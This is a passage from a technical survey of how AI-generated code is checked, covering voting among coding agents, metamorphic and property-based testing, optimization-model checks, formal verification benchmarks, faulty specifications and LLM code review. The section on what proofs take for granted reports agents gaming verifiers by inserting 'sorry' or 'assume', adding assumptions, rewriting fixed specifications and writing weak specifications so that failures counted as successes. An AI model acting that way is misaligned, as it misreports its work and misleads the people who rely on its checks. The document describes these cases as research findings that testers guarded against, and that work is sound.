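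Some supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misstating what the experiment had done, and point out that it tested only whether the versions failed independently. Even when failures aren't independent, several versions can be better than one, as Hatton later argued. But engineers can't then calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can establish independence at the level of reliability aircraft need.

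### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

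Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in programs from several companies' models, so changing the language or the model often didn't remove it.

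Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, across all 17,296 possible groups of three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

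In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They kept only programs that had passed three basic tests, then counted how many of the remaining tests both programs in each pair failed. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is 6 × 6/30, or 1.2. Across all pairs, shared failures averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary tests and 3.39 above it on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

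That calculation treats all tests in a group as equally hard, so part of the excess may reflect difficult tests rather than similar programs, though a vote goes wrong in either case. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

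The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97 with voting, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A user who knows which model is best may therefore do better using it alone. The study didn't include the largest models available at the time, and current models may make different mistakes.

Language models also share errors outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% figure doesn't apply directly to code, because wrong programs can produce many more different outputs than a multiple-choice question has options.

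*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies used different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear whether better models will make agreement between programs more or less informative.

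### Relations between runs

A single program can also contradict itself. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change when the input is changed in a known way. Reordering a list, for example, shouldn't change its median. The faulty median function returns 3 for [1,2,3,4], and these are its results after four changes:

| Change | New list | Required output | Actual output | Result |
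|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the list | [4,2,1,3] | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| Add 10 to every value | [11,12,13,14] | 13 | 13 | Pass |
| Negate every value | [−1,−2,−3,−4] | −3 | −2 | Fail |
| Raise the largest value to 40 | [1,2,3,40] | 3 | 3 | Pass |

The function always takes the upper of the two middle values. Negation exposes this error because it reverses the order of the list, so the upper middle value becomes the lower one. The tester can see that 3 and −2 can't both be right without knowing that the true medians are 2.5 and −2.5.

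A wrong program can pass all four checks. Suppose a function meant to compute the median instead drops the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. On lists of three or more values, it obeys every relation in the table. It returns the correct median, 2.5, for [1,2,3,4], but for [1,2,3,7,50] it returns 4 instead of 3. The relations also hold for functions other than the median, so passing the checks doesn't show that a program computes the median.

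Which relations are valid also depends on the specification. Python's `median_high` would fail the negation check even though it is correct, because it is meant to return the larger middle value. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, describe the lasting weakness of metamorphic testing as the inability to be sure that the relations are valid, since people guess them, extract them from existing programs or collect them from crowds.

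### Property-based testing

Property-based testing automates the choice of inputs. The programmer writes a property that must hold on every permitted input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs in search of one that violates it. The property can be a metamorphic relation or a rule about a single output, such as that a sorting function must return its values in order. QuickCheck, written for the language Haskell, popularised the method, and Hypothesis is a widely used tool for Python. Here is the negation relation in Hypothesis:

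```python
@given(lists(integers(), min_size=1))
def test_negation(xs):
    assert median([-x for x in xs]) == -median(xs)
```

The first line restricts the test to non-empty lists of whole numbers. When a list fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also fails, which makes the cause much easier to see. For the faulty median function, it might reduce a long list of large numbers to [0,1]. The function returns 1 for that list, so the relation requires −1 for its negation, but the function returns 0.

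The generator has to produce inputs that reveal the error, here lists of even length, and the property has to be correct. A model might read the faulty function and propose the property that the median is always a value in the list. The faulty function satisfies this property on every list, but a correct function violates it on [1,2,3,4] by returning 2.5.

### Changing the numbers in an optimization model

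Checks of this kind are most developed for optimization models. A language model writes code that defines an objective, such as minimizing delivery cost, and a set of constraints. A solver then finds the best plan, but the user usually has no known answer to compare it with.

Error messages help with only a minority of the failures in such models. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) puts pure coding errors at 21–31% of failures. Most of the rest come from models that run normally but describe the wrong problem.

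Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, look for missing parts by changing the numbers in the problem. A language model first lists the limits, costs and other quantities in the description. ReLoop then makes an extreme change to each one, such as cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value or multiplying a demand by 100, and solves the problem again. If *z* is the original best value and *z*′ the new one, it calculates the relative change |*z*′ − *z*|/|*z*|:

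- **Below 5%:** ReLoop treats the quantity as probably missing from the code and has the model attempt a repair.
- **From 5% to 30%:** It records the result as uncertain and changes nothing.
- **Above 30%, or no possible plan:** It treats the quantity as present.

Suppose a bakery earns £2 per loaf, uses 1 kg of flour per loaf, and has 30 kg of flour and warehouse space for 100,000 loaves. The best plan is to bake 30 loaves for £60. If the model leaves out the flour limit, cutting the flour to 0.03 kg doesn't change the calculated profit, and ReLoop correctly flags the model. But ReLoop also flags a correct model when it cuts the warehouse space to 100 loaves, because the bakery still has flour for only 30 and the profit stays at £60.

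### What ReLoop catches

Lian and colleagues tested ReLoop on 190 retail planning problems that combine many constraints, such as shelf life, storage and delivery times. They counted a program as correct if its best value was within 0.01% of the reference. Without ReLoop, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that produced a possible plan for 91.1% of the problems, but only one of the 190 (0.5%) was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 got 22.6% correct, though its programs produced a plan for only 72.1% of the problems.

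ReLoop raised Claude's figures to 100% and 31.1%. The survey credits changing the parameters with the rise in correctness, but Lian and colleagues report that a more structured prompt alone had already raised correctness to 31.1%, so changing the parameters added nothing further to it. Changing them helped on MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark of simpler problems, where it corrected 11 programs and broke 2, raising Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%.

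The method works best when a program is nearly right and lacks one constraint or cost. A program that enters a cost of £2 as £20 still responds to a change in that cost, so the method misses the error. Many of Claude's remaining programs had broken the whole problem down wrongly but still responded plausibly to changes. If the language model leaves a limit out of its list of quantities, ReLoop never tests that limit.

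ReLoop's safeguard against bad repairs can also undo good ones. It reverses any repair that changes the best value by more than 4%. If the program in the bakery example left out the flour limit, it would plan 100,000 loaves. Restoring the limit would cut the profit from £200,000 to £60, so ReLoop would reverse the repair.

The solver can also help a language model judge the program. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes a method in which the solver generates simpler questions about a candidate, for example by altering a constraint or hiding some variables. These questions are easier for the model than the full problem, but the verdict still depends on the model's judgement.

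### Tests that a faithful model cannot fail

Li and Hai replace ReLoop's thresholds with rules they prove from optimization theory. Each number in a description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, that limits how the best value can change when the number changes. They call a model faithful if it uses every number in its stated role. A faithful model passes all their tests, so a failure proves that the model isn't faithful, but an unfaithful model can pass too.

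One test is to raise a requirement and check whether the best plan's profit increases. The profit can't increase in a faithful model, because every plan that meets the stricter requirement also meets the old one. Suppose the code limits the bakery to 20 loaves for the school, when it should require at least 20. The solver then plans 20 loaves, for a profit of £40. Raising the number to 25 increases the profit to £50, so the model must be wrong.

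A second test, which Li and Hai call a crush test, reduces a capacity to zero when that should make every plan impossible. With no warehouse space, the bakery can't supply the school's 20 loaves, so a faithful model must have no feasible plan. A model without the warehouse limit still returns £60, so it fails the test. Unlike ReLoop's check, this one doesn't flag a correct model just because the warehouse is usually far from full. But the tester has to know that zero space makes the problem impossible, which Li and Hai establish by solving a correct formulation that someone has already declared.

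The exchange test swaps all the numbers belonging to two interchangeable products. Suppose a bakery has 100 kg of flour and two kinds of bread. White loaves earn £3 and use 2 kg of flour, and brown loaves earn £2 and use 1 kg. The best plan is 100 brown loaves for £200. Suppose the code multiplies the flour for white bread by 10, perhaps because of a unit error. It still returns £200 because the best plan contains no white bread, so comparing the result with the known right answer wouldn't reveal the error. After the swap, a correct model still returns £200 because only the names have changed, but the faulty model returns £150 and fails the test.

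### How many errors the tests find

Li and Hai started from 326 correct models and made 6,947 faulty versions, each with one planted change. They compared their tests with their own version of ReLoop's threshold rule. The first column of results uses a declared correct formulation, and the second uses only what a tester could know without one:

| Models tested | Flagged, correct formulation declared | Flagged, none declared | Flagged by threshold rule |
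|---|---|---|---|
| Correct models | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Cost or profit omitted | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximising and minimising confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

With a declared correct formulation, the tests caught 56.1% of errors across the five main types. They caught 40.4% of the faulty models that still returned the correct best value, which a test suite comparing only that value would accept. The threshold rule caught more errors of most types, but it also flagged over half of the correct models. It flagged models with a doubled objective at the same rate as correct ones, so its flags don't help detect that error.

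The 56.1% doesn't apply to ordinary use, where nobody has a correct formulation to declare. Without one, detection over all 6,947 faulty models falls from 44.5% to 29.2%, and detection of omitted constraints falls to zero. If the code omits the flour limit, a tester who has only the code can't check what should happen when the flour runs out. ReLoop takes its list of limits from the description instead, which lets it find omissions but also causes false alarms.

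Li and Hai prove that adjusting the threshold can't avoid this trade-off. A threshold of zero flags nothing, and any threshold above zero wrongly flags some correct models because their capacity is so large that even an extreme cut doesn't affect the plan.

They also prove that some errors are invisible to their tests:

- **A rescaled objective:** If the code doubles every profit, the best plan stays the same. Li and Hai call this harmless, which is true of the plan, but a user who relies on the profit figure would be misled.
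- **An extra constraint that never matters in the tests:** The model behaves like a correct one on every set of numbers tried, though it might not on others.
- **A consistent error in one number:** Flour use multiplied by 10 still responds in the right direction. Only an exchange test can expose it reliably, and many problems have no two interchangeable products.

The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on identifying the roles correctly. In a trial on models generated by Qwen2.5-7B, a language model identified the roles from the text, and the tests flagged 155 of 562 programs that had returned the right value. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 and found a real defect in 23.2%, but the other 76.8% of the flags came from mistakes in identifying the roles. Skipping a test when the role conflicted with how the program used the number cut the flags from 155 to 13, but it also lowered the share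 of wrong programs caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

### Comparing the mathematics with the code

Language models often write out an optimization problem in mathematical notation before they write the code. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare the two with a tool that uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The tool looks for a plan that satisfies one version but not the other. If none exists, both versions allow exactly the same plans, and the tool then checks whether they also rank those plans in the same order.

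The comparison covers every plan. It usually takes less than a second for problems with fewer than 100 constraints, but it produced a result within ten seconds for only 4 of the 14 problems with 1,000 or more.

Six sizes of Qwen2.5 each attempted 3,034 problems. ORSMT proved that the mathematics and code differed in 1,905 of the attempts and matched in 7,867. Most of the rest lacked usable code or mathematics. ReLoop flagged 181 (9.5%) of the 1,897 differing pairs it was run on, and 29 (0.4%) of 7,859 matching pairs. Li and Hai found a much higher rate, 54.9%, for correct models, perhaps partly because they applied the threshold rule to every number in their own format.

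In one problem that ReLoop passed, a company chooses how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make. The mathematical formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but the code reversed this constraint. Both versions still gave the correct best value, 623, because the best plan was to make 89 trains and no boats or planes. With different profits, the reversed constraint could have changed the plan.

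A mismatch shows that the mathematics or the code is wrong, but not which, and the returned answer may still be right. The 1,716 pairs that ReLoop passed therefore can't all be counted as wrong answers. ReLoop was designed to find missing parts of a program, not to compare the program with written mathematics.

The mathematics and the code can agree and both be wrong, just as two programs can. In a problem about tour packages, both left out two minimum quality requirements, and they differed on a capacity limit. Copying the limit from one to the other made them match, but both still gave the cheapest plan as running no tours, at a cost of zero.

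Across all the problems, ORSMT's repairs raised the share of attempts whose mathematics and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%. Of the 16,053 attempts that matched after repair, only 7,308 (45.5%) had the right answer. The mathematics and code can match even when both omit the same requirement. Zhang and colleagues can check for this by comparing both with the original requirements, but only where those requirements have a formal translation.

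## Formal specifications and proof

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof, instead of sample runs, to show that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. Someone must first write that specification in a formal language, and the proof covers only the properties the specification includes.

### How a verifier checks a loop

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into code, specification and proof. The specification consists of preconditions and postconditions, as in a runtime contract. The proof consists of annotations that are never executed but help the verification tool check whether the code meets the specification.

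*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) gives an example in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The program receives a sorted list and a target value, and returns the positions of the first and last copies of the target, or −1 for both if there are none. To find the first copy, it keeps two markers, `lo` and `hi`, and compares the item halfway between them with the target. If the item is smaller, `lo` moves just past it. Otherwise, `hi` moves to it. This repeats until the markers meet.

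No verifier can follow the loop through every possible list, so the programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that must hold before and after each pass. Here it is that every item before `lo` is smaller than the target, and every item from `hi` onwards is at least as large. The verifier then has to prove the following:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when no items lie before `lo` or from `hi` onwards.
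2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds after it. When the halfway item is too small, for example, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted.
3. When the markers meet, the invariant implies that the first copy of the target, if there is one, is at `lo`.
4. The distance between the markers shrinks on every pass, so the loop stops.

These claims are about all sorted lists. A proof of them covers lists of 100,000 items, the longest this specification permits, and doesn't require running the program on any of those lists.

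Verus and the Dafny language's built-in verifier turn claims about a program into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. The solver looks for values that would make a claim false, and proves the claim if it shows that none exist. By Rice's theorem, no tool can settle every such claim, so the solver sometimes fails to reach an answer for a correct program. The verifier may also reject a correct program because an invariant is missing or too weak.

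In Lean, the claim is a theorem, and a person or a model builds the proof with the help of automated steps called tactics. A fairly small program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone can re-check a Lean proof from its file, while a pass from Verus is a solver's result that can't be re-checked outside Verus.

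Ordinary compilation rarely provides much evidence that a program does its task, because the types rarely describe the task. Acceptance by a verifier is much better evidence, because the verifier has checked the program against a specification, though how much better depends on the specification.

### A verified median function that is wrong

Here is a plausible Dafny specification for the median of a list of whole numbers:

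```dafny
method Median(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures 2 * |set i | 0 <= i < |xs| && xs[i] <= m| >= |xs|
  ensures 2 * |set i | 0 <= i < |xs| && xs[i] >= m| >= |xs|
```

The `requires` line excludes empty lists. The `ensures` lines state that the result is in the list, that at least half the values are no larger than it, and that at least half are no smaller.

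The faulty median function meets this specification on every non-empty list. For a list of length *n*, it returns the item at position *k* of the sorted list, where *k* is *n*/2 rounded down, so the result is in the list. The *k* + 1 items at positions 0 to *k* are no larger than the result, and *k* + 1 is more than *n*/2. The *n* − *k* items from position *k* onwards are no smaller, and *n* − *k* is at least *n*/2. With a verified sorting routine and perhaps a few hints, Dafny could check this argument and accept the function, even though it returns 3 for [1,2,3,4].

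The last two postconditions are the same as the assertions that failed to catch this error when the program ran. Proving them for all lists is far stronger than checking them on a few, but it doesn't help when the conditions permit the wrong answer.

A correct function would fail verification because it returns 2.5 for [1,2,3,4]. That value isn't in the list, so it breaks the first postcondition even if the result type allows fractions. To fix the specification, somebody has to add the rule that the faulty function left out, which is that an even-length list needs the mean of its two middle values.

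### How specifications go wrong

The loose median specification is too weak in one respect and too strict in another. These are some other ways to get it wrong:

| Fault | Example for the median task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The result is in the list. | A function that returns the first item passes. |
| Vacuous | If the list's length is below zero, the result is its median. | Every function passes, because the condition is never true. |
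| Contradictory | For every list, the list is non-empty and the result is its median. | No function passes, because an empty list breaks the rule. |
| Faithful to a misreading | For an even-length list, the result is the mean of the smallest and largest values. | A function that does this passes, and a correct one fails. |

The misreading comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks with specifications that people wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three agents, running on GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, attempt every task and report any specification that contradicted its task. The audit found 80 of the 161 specifications faulty, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding.

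One of the 80 specifications was for the median. For lists of even length, it required the mean of the smallest and largest values. For [1,2,3,4] that gives 2.5, which is correct, so testing the specification on that list would not have revealed the error. For [1,2,3,10] it gives 5.5, but the median is still 2.5.

Many of the other faults were slips in notation. In 15 specifications, the writer joined two conditions with "and" instead of "if … then", as in the contradictory example above. Missing brackets changed the meaning of 12. Another 21 described the wrong behaviour, including one that described decrypting a message instead of encrypting it and one that described finding the smallest prime instead of the largest.

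Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these faults. The Claude agent proved programs correct against 104 of CLEVER's specifications, and 34 of those proofs were for entries the audit had marked as flawed. Those 34 programs may still be correct, because a specification that is too weak accepts correct programs as well as incorrect ones. But Lean's acceptance of the proofs can't show which programs do what the task required.

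A specification can also define the right answer without limiting how long the program may take to find it. *AxDafny* (2026) verified Dafny solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, then translated them to Python and ran the contests' own tests. Only 6 passed. Another 44 exceeded the time limit, 2 exceeded the memory limit, and none failed with a wrong answer. The translation to Python may explain some of the slowness, but *P³* (2026) reports the same problem in Lean, where agents sometimes satisfied a specification with an exponential-time program.

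### Recent success rates

Until recently, the main obstacle was writing the proof. On VeriContest, a set of about 1,000 contest problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems. When given a correct program and its specification, it produced an acceptable proof on the first attempt for only 13.82%.

In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues, who make a Rust verifier based on Lean, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems in their copy of the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean may not have been the main reason for this result, because Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when the team gave it the original Verus task and up to ten attempts at each. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but much of the improvement seems to come from using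 a newer model that can respond to the verifier's error messages.

Results on other benchmarks have risen in a similar way:

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks in Lean | 25.4%, nine models combined | 84.7% or more for each of four agent systems |
| DafnyBench, restoring missing proof hints | About 68%, best model | About 89%, best model |
| CLEVER, writing specification, program and proof | 1 of 161 | Up to 59 of 161 |

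The early VERINA figure comes from the vericoding benchmark, a large collection of verification tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses this figure as a baseline. *Eureka* (2026) reports the later VERINA figure, in November. The later DafnyBench figure is from a re-evaluation for the vericoding benchmark, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes. The earlier and later systems also differed in their tools and number of attempts.

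*Eureka* lists one agent system, Aleph Prover, at 100% on VERINA. Some of the scores in *Eureka* count a proof that the specification is wrong as a success, and nobody has published how many of Aleph Prover's successes, if any, were of this kind. The system may therefore have verified fewer than all 189 programs, although finding a bad specification is also useful.

CLEVER's low score is due more to its specifications than to the agents. On the 78 tasks where the specification was sound and a proof was possible, the Claude agent proved 70 programs correct and the GPT-5.4 agent 72. Larger projects are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing and proving entire multi-module repositories, and the best configuration completed 27 of 43. The strongest agents met over 80% of the individual specifications but failed to find invariants that the modules shared.

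Writing a good specification is now often harder than proving a small program correct. GPT-5.5 managed it for 57.16% of the VeriContest problems.

### Testing the specification

When a model writes both the program and the specification, it can pass verification by writing a weak specification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in Dafny programs that seven open-weight models wrote for 11 contest problems. The models could revise each program up to ten times using the verifier's messages. At its best setting, Gemma 4 31B produced an accepted program for 10 of the 11 problems. GPT-OSS 120B produced none from a description alone, but 9 when it also received the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs).

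Erfan and colleagues then ran accepted programs on tests from uDebug, a site where contest programmers share difficult inputs. The tests exposed "several instances" of programs that Dafny had verified against weak specifications. Such a program might, for example, return a constant that satisfied its postcondition. They give no count, so the error rate among the verified programs is unknown, and with only 11 problems any estimate would have been rough.

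Outside tests check the program, so they reveal a weak specification only if the program is also wrong. Xie and colleagues tested VeriContest's specifications directly, using wrong answers. They generated about 2,250 per problem on average by planting bugs in correct programs and altering correct outputs. They then converted postconditions into code that accepts or rejects an answer, and a postcondition that accepts a wrong answer is incomplete.

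The conversion worked for 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those (7.0%) accepted at least one wrong answer. At that stage, each problem already had a verified program and a specification that experts had reviewed. In the search problem, the specification did not require the returned position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8. Reviewers read the 152 postconditions that could not be converted and found 13 more incomplete ones. Over the whole project, 132 specifications needed correction.

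The same test would expose the loose median specification, which accepts 3 for [1,2,3,4], but only if somebody knows that 3 is wrong. Xie and colleagues relied on programs that the contest sites' judges had accepted, and a user's new request has no such program.

Models also tend to write weak conditions for points inside a program. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had models add assertions to correct programs. In a program that merges overlapping time intervals, a useful assertion checks that the intervals are sorted by start time before merging begins. It catches a faulty version that sorts them by end time. An assertion that the list's length is at least zero catches no faults, because a length is never negative.

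Each assertion received one score for how often it held in correct runs and another for the share of relevant faulty variants it rejected. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly old model, averaged 63% on the first measure and 26% on the second. Training on assertions that had already rejected faulty programs raised these to 81% and 68%. After the same training, postconditions still rejected only 46% of the faulty variants. These scores come from running the assertions, so they offer no guarantee for inputs that were not tested.

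### Comparing a specification with another description

CLEVER scores a model's specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to the benchmark's specification. A Claude agent judged that it had written valid specifications for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove equivalence for only 67. The benchmark's specification was often the faulty one. In 13 tasks, the description allowed more than one reasonable reading, such as whether a filtered list must keep its original order.

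An equivalence proof can also be worthless. In two cases, Lean accepted that two specifications were equivalent because no program could satisfy either.

Another approach is to translate back. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to circuit designs. A model describes a circuit in words, then rebuilds the circuit from the description alone. An equivalence checker compares the two circuits. A mismatch may mean the description is wrong or ambiguous, or the model made a mistake in rebuilding.

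Suppose the same method is applied to the faulty median function. If the description is "returns the median", the rebuilt function should return 2.5 for [1,2,3,4], and the checker will find the difference unless the model makes the same mistake when it rebuilds the function. If the description is "returns the upper middle value", the functions will match, but a user who reads the description may notice that it isn't what they asked for, which is probably the best reason to translate a specification into words.

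People miss errors in formal specifications too. People wrote CLEVER's specifications, and half were faulty. Pairs of experts reviewed the 152 postconditions that VeriContest couldn't test and initially disagreed on 21, 10 of which turned out to be incomplete.

Some developers therefore limit how much they rely on generated specifications. *VERI-SURE* (Liu, Zhou and Jiang, 2026) has a model turn a circuit's description into a formal contract, from which checks are derived. The results of these checks serve only as hints for debugging, and a design must still pass a trusted set of tests.

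With formal verification, somebody has to compare the specification, rather than the program, with what the user wanted, and the machine compares the program with the specification. A second formal specification could be used to check the first, but somebody would have to compare that one with what the user wanted too.

### What the proof takes for granted

Verifiers let users assume claims without proving them, which is convenient while a proof is unfinished. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Verus has an `assume` statement. An agent can misuse these features to get a program accepted, so Xie and colleagues ran Verus with an option that forbids them.

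An agent can also alter the statement it is supposed to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, the Kimi agent sometimes added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a specification that was supposed to be fixed. Because of these edits, some failures were reported as successes until Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text.

Even a complete Lean proof may rest on extra axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that one configuration with Claude Opus 5 solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when proofs that used disallowed axioms didn't count.

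Proofs about translated code also assume that the translation is correct. Serbanuta and colleagues' proofs are about Lean versions of the Rust programs, so if the translator made an error, a valid proof could be about a different program. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original's. The translation also preserves overflow. The Rust median function would fail in Lean too when it adds two values of 2 billion, so nobody could prove it correct for those inputs.

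The specifications also needed translating. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007. An agent reviewed 211 of the rest and found none wrong or weakened, but that seems to leave 138 that nobody checked individually. In 27 problems, the team had to rewrite part of the code or specification before translating it, for example by replacing a floating-point square root with a whole-number one.

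These assumptions have failed in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved their core protocols correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unproved code that connected each system to its network and files, and none were found in the proved protocols.

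### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about symbols and the rules for manipulating them, but a running program is a physical process that depends on a compiler, a processor and memory. We have to observe a particular machine to find out whether it follows the rules. Even a correct proof of a median function can't guarantee that a computer with a faulty memory chip will print 2.5.

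Fetzer was right about that, which is a good reason to run programs as well as prove them correct. But the proof is still useful, because it rules out a whole class of errors on every permitted input if the machine follows the rules. A few successful runs can't do that. The study of distributed systems supports both points, since all the bugs it found were outside the proved protocols.

Supporters of verification also argue that a specification is short and easier to inspect than a long program. This is true of sorting, for example, where the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input, however complicated the method is. Nobody needs to read the proof, because a machine checks it.

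The specification of a small program is often about as long as the program itself. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33. A complete specification for a function that computes the median is longer than the function, which takes one line. In CLEVER, whose tasks are also small, a missing bracket changed the meaning of some specifications. Reading a specification is easier than reading the program only if the reader knows the notation well enough to notice such a mistake.

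## Review by language models and by people

Unlike a compile-and-run filter, a reviewer can compare the code with the task. Someone who reads "return the median" beside the faulty median function can notice, without running it, that it never averages the two middle values when the number of values is even. A reviewer also has some idea of what people usually mean. If a request for an invoice function doesn't mention privacy, a reviewer can still object that customers shouldn't be able to read each other's invoices. But a review is a judgement, and like any other check it can produce false acceptances and false rejections.

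### How models review code

The simplest way to review code with a language model is to have it read the task and the code and give a yes-or-no verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) calls this execution-free judging. The method is appealing because nobody has to set up an environment to run the code. Ahmad and colleagues used a variation, ratings out of 5, to select training data.

A developer can also ask the model to support a rejection with an explanation, a corrected program or a counterexample (an input that makes the program fail, such as [1,2,3,4] for the median function).

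In a round trip, a model describes what the code does, and then a model compares that description with the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) applies this to Bash commands and acknowledges that it relies on the model to describe the code and match the descriptions correctly. As with the description check in *PrivCode++*, the median error goes unnoticed if the model describes the function as returning the median. A more literal description includes the error, but the comparison must still catch it.

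### Verdicts on short programs

Early language-model judges of code were poor. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recognised only 46% of the correct Python programs and accepted 35% of the incorrect ones as correct.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o, a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. When asked only whether each program was correct, the models accepted 11.5% of the faulty programs on average and rejected 41.9% of the correct ones. When they were also asked to explain and fix the code, false acceptances fell to 7.9%, but false rejections rose to 60.7%. In nearly half of the false rejections, the reason given was an error in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14%, the reason given was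 a requirement that the task did not contain.

Some of those rejections were probably right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that the benchmark's code for checking its MBPP programs never ran the tests. Several "correct" programs were wrong. With corrected labels, the newer models did far better:

| Request | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
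|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.8% | 5.9% |

The rejection rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for wrong labels mainly among programs that the models had rejected. Even at these rates, false alarms make up a large share of rejections when most programs are correct. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, a model given the explain-and-fix request rejects about 10 faulty programs and 5 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections are mistaken.

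The low rate of false acceptance may also be an underestimate, because people or tools had planted most of the errors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted errors with ones that language models had made when writing Verilog, a language for designing circuits. On the same 42 designs, 12 models reviewing the code missed 28 of 504 of the language models' errors, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Unlike a planted error, which often changes a single symbol, a model's own error sits in code that looks right throughout.

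Mahmud's main test used 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules, all of which compiled. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Much of the over-rejection came from the standard request, which asked for the verdict before the reason. One model declared a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that it was faulty. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before giving its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. Taking a majority vote among five answers from the same model didn't help, because the five nearly always agreed.

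### Patches that had already passed tests

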